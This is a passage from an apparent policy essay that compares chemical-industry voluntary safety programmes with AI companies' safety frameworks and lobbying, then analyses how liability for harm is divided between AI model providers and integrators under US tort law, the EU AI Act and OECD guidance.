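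Before the Bhopal disaster, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 per cent on average. The drop was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the scheme began. It shrank because accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Members were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members.

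Barnett and King also tested whether people had begun to forget Bhopal, and found no significant effect of elapsed time. They think communication is the likely explanation. A city official who has toured a plant and knows its dangers learns less from an accident there, and may be less inclined to demand new rules for everyone. But they did not measure how much members communicated, so this remains a theory.

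The finding fits Givel's account, since investors seem to have expected fewer costs from angry customers or new regulation, though it does not show that anyone deceived the public. It suggests that the industry could benefit from the programme even if members polluted no less, and most of the pollution studies found that they polluted no less. An association that already gets this benefit has little reason to make its programme stricter.

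### The advisory panel and the telephone test

The association set up a Public Advisory Panel in 1989 and advertised that the panel directly involved the public in shaping Responsible Care. Partridge, a philosopher, joined in 1994. The association chose the panel's members, agenda and speakers. The panel had no research budget, and its only staff were outside facilitators, whose integrity Partridge praises.

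At first the panel met four times a year, usually for three days. After 1996 it met three times a year for two days, and the association asked for the panel's opinion less often and presented it with finished policies more often. The panel's main complaint each year was about the association's lobbying and public relations. In December 2000 the association phoned the members to say the panel was ending. A successor, the Leadership Dialogue, lasted until 2006.

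Partridge suspects that the association waited to see who would win the 2000 presidential election, because the calls came a couple of days after the Supreme Court settled it in favour of George W. Bush. He admits that this is speculation. He left the panel convinced that the industry needed government regulation, although the plants he visited and several executives had impressed him, and he saw no reason to doubt figures showing large falls in accidents and toxic releases.

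Whatever the association's motives, the panel provided no real oversight. It could not investigate independently, the association did not have to follow its advice, and the people it criticised could abolish it.

The programme also promised openness to people living near chemical plants. A former president of the association had invited the public to "track us" instead of trusting the industry. In 1998 LaPlante and other campaigners from the Public Interest Research Groups took up the invitation. In each of 25 states, they chose up to ten plants owned by members, picking those with the largest reported toxic releases. Volunteers and staff then phoned 187 plants without saying which group they were from.

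They asked for the contact person each plant had named under federal disclosure law, and tried at least three times to reach that person. Their seven questions covered subjects such as cancer-causing chemicals, transport accidents and emergency plans.

| Result | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reached who could answer | 72 | 39% |
| Contact answered no questions | 33 | 18% |
| Contact answered some questions | 40 | 21% |
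| Contact answered every question | 42 | 22% |

The campaigners scored generously, counting partial answers and not checking whether answers were correct. But they wanted a stricter disclosure law, and some of their questions asked for information that federal law did not require companies to publish. They also did not phone non-members, who might have done worse. Of the 115 plants where they reached the contact person, 71 per cent answered at least some questions.

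The test is still good evidence that the scheme was hollow, because a member could name a contact person and advertise its openness yet not answer a neighbour's questions. One contact in Delaware even tracked down the caller at work and threatened to discredit him.

### The industry's own case

The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* describes a much stronger programme than the one the campaigners tested, with compulsory outside audits, a security code adopted after the September 2001 attacks, and nearly 230 community advisory panels. Nearly 100 transporters, warehouses and other logistics organisations have accepted the same requirements as manufacturers.

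The council has also long said that its members' injury rates are several times lower than those of American manufacturing as a whole, but this does not show that Responsible Care caused the difference. Chemical plants are highly automated, and a process operator is less likely to be hurt on an ordinary day than someone who cuts metal or carries heavy loads. Members are also larger than most manufacturers and can afford more safety staff.

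Critics have used equally weak figures. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' sites from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline. But the count includes incidents ranging from oil sheens to fatal disasters, and it does not cover other companies. The earlier comparison of serious accidents at members' and non-members' plants, which favours the industry, is better evidence than either figure.

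### Two voluntary programmes for hazard data

In 1998 the EPA found that only 7 per cent of the chemicals sold in the largest volumes had a full set of basic safety tests, and that 43 per cent had none. Later that year it launched the High Production Volume Challenge with two industry associations and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The programme targeted about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. A company that sponsored a chemical promised to summarise the existing data and run any missing tests, and the results were due to be public by 2005.

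Companies sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, according to the EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships*. But in June 2004, 532 chemicals on the original list had neither a sponsor nor an exemption, the Environmental Defense Fund (2004) reported. Its senior scientist, Richard Denison, criticised the companies responsible but called the programme as a whole "incredibly successful" in Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). The EPA claimed "outstanding progress" in a status report that year.

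*High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) was harsher. Two and a half years after the deadline, companies had submitted only 47 per cent of the final data sets, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA, Industry Get Low Marks for Program to Identify Chemical Hazards*. The average grade the group gave first submissions had fallen from a B-plus in 2001 to a C-minus in 2006. The EPA had ordered tests for just 6 per cent of the chemicals that nobody had volunteered. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) notes that the agency was still proposing rules for the last 45 in January 2012.

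The Challenge was slow and incomplete, but it gave the public a lot of data it had not had before. Its main weakness was that a company could stay out for years without paying for any tests while its competitors paid for theirs.

The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program did worse. The EPA announced it in 2000 to assess the risks that 23 chemicals posed to children, and by June 2001 companies had volunteered to sponsor 20 of them. For each chemical, the sponsor first submitted what it knew about hazards and exposure, and a panel of outside experts considered whether that was enough. The EPA could then ask for up to two rounds of more detailed data, but the sponsor could refuse each request.

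The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children’s Health Protection Goals* (2011) found that only a fraction of the assessments had been completed. Some companies chose not to collect more data, and the EPA decided not to use its legal powers to make them. The agency had also chosen the chemicals without considering how children behave or what their products commonly contain. By 2011 the programme had stopped operating, and the EPA had no plans to revive, replace or formally end it.

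This programme produced few finished assessments, although finding sponsors for 20 of the 23 chemicals made it look successful. The evidence of industry capture is weaker. Companies benefited from the EPA's decision not to enforce, but the inspector general did not report that they had caused it. The law was a large obstacle. Before the EPA could order tests, it had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk or could lead to substantial exposure, and that existing data were inadequate. It had required tests for only 200 existing chemicals since 1976, out of roughly 84,000 on the market. In 2016, Congress made such orders easier to issue.

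### The security programme that Congress let lapse

From 2007, the US government's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards regulated security at sites with dangerous amounts of any of about 300 chemicals, partly to stop people from stealing ingredients for weapons. The programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites by 2023. Inspectors made around 160 visits a month and found at least one security gap on more than a third of them. Sites submitted about 9,000 names a month for the government to check against its terrorist database.

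The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because the law had an expiry date and one senator, Rand Paul, was able to block a quick Senate vote to renew it. Three days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for an extension. The American Chemistry Council had also asked Congress to renew the programme, so industry capture did not cause the lapse. Inspectors had found many gaps, which shows that the programme did not exist only on paper.

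CISA, the agency that ran the programme, can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or submit names. It offers free advice and visits to sites that want them. Many companies have probably kept the fences and cameras they had paid for, but the agency cannot check, and it may not learn about new sites. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system that companies had used to submit their security plans. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the programme. The council's security code still binds its members, but not the many other companies that hold these chemicals.

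### Warning signs

These cases suggest questions to ask about AI companies' safety commitments.

| Warning sign | Chemical example | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promise openness but lobby for secrecy | Audit privilege laws | Does a company's lobbying match its published commitments? |
| The people under review control the reviewers | Public Advisory Panel | Who chooses outside testers and can dismiss them? |
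| Signing up counts as success | Children's chemical programme | Does anyone measure results? |
| Companies that stay out avoid the costs | Unsponsored chemicals | Do companies weaken their safeguards when competitors have none? |
| The duty can disappear easily | Facility security programme | Who can change a safety threshold, and how quickly? |

### Have AI companies loosened their frameworks?

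Each leading AI company writes its own safety framework and can change it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk. It also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would first announce the change and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk.

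In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it gave up its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing would not help if less careful competitors continued.

Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the closely related category of persuasion. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic promises regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

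The evidence is mixed, but I worry most about changes that make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. The argument for them is reasonable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a worse one, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the standard. A company may also have a good reason to narrow a standard a week before a release, but it should expect people to ask whether the model would have failed the old standard.

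California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. This makes changes easier to notice, but the company still decides what the framework requires.

### Who checks the companies?

AI companies also have considerable control over outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute does not depend on their fees, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The EU's code of practice, however, generally requires outside evaluators.

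Industry influence was an issue there too. Independent experts drafted the code, but two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had attended special workshops with the drafters while other participants had much less access. The providers did not get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the code.

The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has more power than the chemical industry's panel ever had. It can stop a release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. But its members are OpenAI directors, so it cannot replace an outside auditor.

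### What AI companies have lobbied for

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. In August it asked California to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar federal agreement. That month its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped back a new political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation. Meta set up its own political funds.

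Anthropic has mostly lobbied for AI regulation. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Support for regulation can also be self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of harming start-ups. The accusation does not fit SB 53 well, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge would be more convincing if Anthropic backed expensive requirements that small competitors also had to meet.

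New York's RAISE Act comes closer to meeting the test for capture. Technology companies lobbied against the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes before signing it in December. The maximum fine for repeated violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, which is very little for a leading AI company. Hochul had the legitimate aim of making the law resemble California's, so that companies would not face very different rules in each state. The final law also kept the duty to report safety incidents, and a deadline for doing so that is usually much shorter than California's.

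## Dividing duties and liability between provider and integrator

When voluntary codes and regulators fail to prevent harm, a court may have to decide which company in the supply chain pays for it. American courts mostly do this under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. The Kurdish victims lost their case against Alcolac because they had to show that the company meant to help Iraq, whereas most tort cases require only carelessness or a missing warning.

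### The duty to warn

Every seller in a hazardous product's supply chain generally has a duty to warn about dangers it knows or could have known about. A company that sells raw materials may never meet the people who use the finished product, so courts have developed several defences for such suppliers.

Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound component is not liable for a defective finished product unless it helped integrate the component and that integration caused the defect. The bulk-supplier defence applies the same idea to raw materials. In 1998 a California court applied it to a company that supplied silicone for breast implants, and set four conditions: the material must not be inherently dangerous, the buyer must be sophisticated, the buyer must substantially change the material, and the supplier must have only a limited role in making the final product. The silicone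 company met all four, so it did not have to warn patients, even though it knew what the buyer was making.

Suppliers of dangerous materials need a different defence, the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine. The supplier must prove that it warned its buyer, or that it knew the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users. Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly.

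A maker of ski bindings succeeded with this kind of argument. It had told a rental shop that the bindings might not release from certain boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no effective way to reach each skier, and the shop had its own duty to look after its customers.

### The asbestos broker

William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe from 1969 to 1979 and learned in 2011 that he had a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville made the pipe, which contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos. Webb sued Special Electric, which had arranged sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville, for failing to warn him. The jury put 49 per cent of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18 per cent on Special Electric and the rest on others.

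The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, but the Supreme Court of California disagreed in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Johns-Manville was one of the most knowledgeable asbestos companies in the country, but nobody had shown that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

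Two of the seven judges wanted a stricter rule, under which a supplier must either warn its buyer or know that the buyer is aware of the danger. They argued that warning a direct customer is very little burden. They also thought that modern information technology might let suppliers identify and warn the people who use their materials.

### Could an AI provider use these defences?

Courts developed these rules for physical products and have not settled how far they apply to AI models. If they do apply, a provider would probably struggle to use the bulk-supplier defence for a restricted model. The provider restricted the model because it considered some of the capabilities dangerous. Its role is also not limited to supply, because it runs the model each time a user sends a request, whereas the silicone company had nothing more to do with its product after delivery.

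The sophisticated-intermediary defence suits AI better. A provider could show that it told an integrator about a weakness and had good reason to expect the integrator to protect its users. But it could not assume that a good software company already knew a new model's weaknesses, just as Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos did not prove that it understood crocidolite.

Neither defence helps much when the user is the danger, because an attacker will ignore a warning.

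### Supplying someone who is likely to do harm

Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person who supplies something can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. In 1982 Washington State's highest court allowed a claim against a gun shop over a rifle that a drunk man took from the counter and used to kill his wife.

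The entrustment rule depends on facts the supplier already has, so a supplier that asks its customers few questions may be harder to sue. Anti-diversion laws avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to ask. Entrustment is also limited to physical harm, but many cyberattacks cause only financial loss, and American courts often restrict claims for such loss between strangers.

### The lawsuits against Amazon

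A group of Washington State cases concerns what a seller must do about misuse it has heard about. In 2020 and 2021, four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a laboratory chemical they had bought from Amazon. The Washington Supreme Court's *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) sets out their families' allegations that the product had no legitimate household use and that bereaved parents had been contacting Amazon about such deaths since 2018. The families also allege that Amazon kept selling it without checking customers' ages and deleted reviews in which relatives described what had happened.

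An appeal court ruled for Amazon, relying on older cases in which judges treated suicide as a voluntary act for which others were usually not responsible. On 19 February 2026 the state's highest court reversed that decision. It held that Amazon must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from selling the chemical, and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were foreseeable. Families have brought ten such lawsuits, according to a news report on the Washington Courts website.

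The ruling does not mean that Amazon is liable. The judges had to assume that the allegations were true, and Amazon can still argue at trial that the buyers misused the product. Amazon objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a seller to stop selling a product, and that a retailer could face a lawsuit after hearing of one case. The court said Amazon was overstating the effect of an early ruling, but did not say how much misuse would be enough. That uncertainty matters for sellers of ordinary goods, but less on the facts alleged here, where the warnings went on for years and the product had no household use to weigh against them.

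The privacy group EPIC, which supported the families, argues in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* that Amazon collects so much data about its users that it has greater insight into how they are likely to use a product. The argument would apply even more strongly to an AI provider that can read its users' requests. But it could also give providers a reason to keep less data, since a company that cannot see misuse is harder to blame for it.

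### Lawsuits against AI providers

No American court appears to have held a provider liable for harm done through an independent integrator's product. The closest ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character Technologies' app. She sued the company and Google, where Character Technologies' founders had previously worked on similar technology.

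A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google, including one that treated it as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable for the finished product when it takes part in integrating the component, and Garcia had alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegation never went to a jury. The ruling may not help someone who sues a provider that only sold API access, because Google allegedly did much more than that.

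Many current lawsuits concern products that the provider offers directly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. Private plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in November 2025, claiming that the chatbot had encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026.

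These cases may establish when a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. They are unlikely to settle how a model provider and an integrator should divide that responsibility, because OpenAI both develops the model and runs ChatGPT.

### Regulating the integrator, the provider or neither

In a March 2025 paper, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared three ways to deal with businesses that modify another company's model, whether by training it further or by making changes around it, such as connecting it to new tools. Research they cite found that most such techniques improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. It can also weaken a model's safeguards even if the new data is harmless, so a well-meaning business may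 not notice.

A government could regulate integrators directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model and report incidents. The regulator could then act against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are many integrators. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small companies might also leave the market or ignore the rules.

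The government could instead make the provider control what its customers change. The provider would vet customers who want to modify the model, forbid some changes, watch for others, and leave a safety margin in its own tests. This involves far fewer companies, and many providers already do some of it. But to be safe, a provider might ban useful changes, and it has little control over a model whose weights it has published. The regulator might be unable to act against the customer, and a provider could set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the provider to do.

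The third option is to rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with dangers that nobody predicted, and they act only on harm that has happened. However, the companies hold most of the evidence a victim would need, and tort law develops slowly. Webb handled the pipe in the 1970s, but California's highest court did not adopt the sophisticated-intermediary rule in his case until 2016.

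Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties for providers whenever governments regulate them, and duties for other businesses only if harm continues. Even then, a business would have duties only if the original model was regulated and the business either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had another reason to think that its change created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

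This order seems sensible, especially since they found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. But they left out businesses that use a model unchanged. Such a business can still do a lot of damage by giving the wrong customer access, and a test based on modification would not cover that business.

### When an integrator becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for a model and for a system, the finished product that contains the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the model's provider normally keeps the model duties and the integrator takes on the system duties. If the provider has clearly excluded the EU market and the integrator sells there anyway, the integrator becomes responsible for the model too.

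An integrator can also take on duties for a model by changing it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this normally happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the integrator does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with "systemic risk", the legal term for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others.

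Few integrators will come near these thresholds. If a provider used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, an integrator would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to become responsible for it. Further training with 1 per cent of the original amount would use 6 × 10²³, or 3 per cent of that threshold. An integrator that crosses the threshold mainly has to document its own changes and new training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their model duties.

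Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, because a short training run can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission's threshold is not legally binding, and the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A court could therefore decide that a dangerous modification meets this test even if it used little computing power. Until a court does so, most integrators can reasonably assume that their modifications do not meet it.

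Other rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that bought a general office assistant and sold it as a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties, even if it hadn't changed the model. If a company only puts its own name on a high-risk system, it and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the duties differently, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*.

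None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) came out in June.

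A new EU directive on product liability, rather than the AI Act, governs who compensates a victim. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective product, and from the maker of a defective component that caused the defect, without proving that either was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked business could not use the directive.

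### What the OECD expects

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published voluntary guidance on responsible AI for companies. It sorts them into suppliers of inputs (such as data, computing power and investment), companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies that use AI in their business. Providers and integrators are both in the middle group, so the same six steps apply to both. They should:

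1. build responsible conduct into their policies and management
2. identify actual and possible harms
3. stop, prevent or reduce those harms
4. track the results
5. tell people what they have done
6. help to put things right where appropriate.

How much a company should do depends on its size, how severe the harm is, and whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business partner. Distinguishing these kinds of involvement is useful for supply chains because a provider can have some responsibility for an integrator's conduct without being equally to blame. Governments run contact points that handle complaints under the OECD's wider standards for companies, but these are not law.

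### A worked example

Suppose a small security firm builds a tool on a restricted model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The provider has vetted the firm and approved the product. (Anthropic does not yet approve such products, so this would have to involve another provider or a future arrangement.) A delivery company hires the firm, saying it wants to test its own network. A manager there then enters a competitor's network address as the target, and the tool breaks in and copies the competitor's customer list.

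The table gives each duty to the company best able to perform it.

| Duty | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and disclose its known weaknesses | Provider | Only the provider has full access to the model |
| Check that the security firm is genuine | Provider | It decides who gets the restricted model |
| Test the finished tool | Security firm | It chose the instructions and connected the attack software |
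| Check the client and its right to test each target | Security firm | It deals with the client and knows the targets |
| Block targets that are not on the approved list | Security firm, with a check by the provider | The firm controls the tool, and the provider can refuse requests without an approved target |
| Look for signs of misuse | Both | The provider can compare customers, and the firm knows what this client ordered |
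| Cut off the client | Security firm first, then the provider | The firm can close one account, and the provider can step in if it does not |
| Test only systems it has permission to test | Client | It knows its own intentions |

The check on targets would probably have prevented this attack. The firm could send the client a random code to publish on the network it wants tested. The delivery company could do this on its own network but not on its competitor's. The tool should refuse any address that has not passed the check, even if the manager has a convincing explanation.

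The provider could make this check a condition of approval and test it by posing as a client. The provider should not have to investigate every client itself, because that would repeat the firm's work with less information. But it would need an identifier for each client so that it could block only the delivery company.

### Who would pay?

The delivery company would be the obvious defendant, and its manager would probably have committed a crime. The competitor could also sue the security firm for negligence if the firm had skipped the target check, though the limits on claims for financial loss might block that claim. If the firm had done a proper check and the manager had got around it with forged documents, the claim would be much weaker.

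The provider's liability would depend mostly on what it knew. If it had vetted the firm, disclosed the model's weaknesses and seen nothing unusual, a court would have little reason to blame it. The case would be different if the firm's clients had attacked strangers three times that year, and the provider had received a complaint each time but renewed the firm's access without asking questions. The competitor could then argue, as the families do against Amazon, that the provider kept supplying a product after learning how people were misusing it. A jury could also divide the fault, as one did in Webb's case.

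The contract might require the firm to reimburse the provider for any damages. That decides who finally pays, but it does not stop the competitor from suing the provider. Reimbursement clauses are also worth little if the firm has no money, so a provider could require firms to carry insurance.

### What would still go wrong

Even if everyone performed these duties, some attacks would get through, because someone can control a network without having permission to attack it. An administrator about to be dismissed could publish the code and then use the tool against their employer. The firm could ask a second person at the client to approve the test, but that person could be colluding with the administrator.

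Each company may also have only part of the evidence. The provider might notice that the tool is copying customer records, which few tests require, but not know whose records they are. The firm knows the target but might not read what the model is doing. A contract could require the provider to alert the firm immediately and the firm to reply within an hour, with the client's access suspended until it does. This would interrupt some legitimate tests, but that seems acceptable for a tool that can break into networks.

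The largest gap is in telling the victim. The competitor may not find out that anyone has copied its customer list, let alone which model they used, and it cannot sue companies it does not know were involved. The AI Act's incident reports go to the authorities and cover much more serious harms than a stolen customer list. Data-protection laws may require the competitor to tell its customers about the theft, but only after it has discovered it. The security firm is in the best position to tell the competitor, because it knows both the target and the client, but it also has the most to lose, since the competitor could then sue it. The provider should therefore have to make sure that someone tells the victim, and do so itself if the firm does not.
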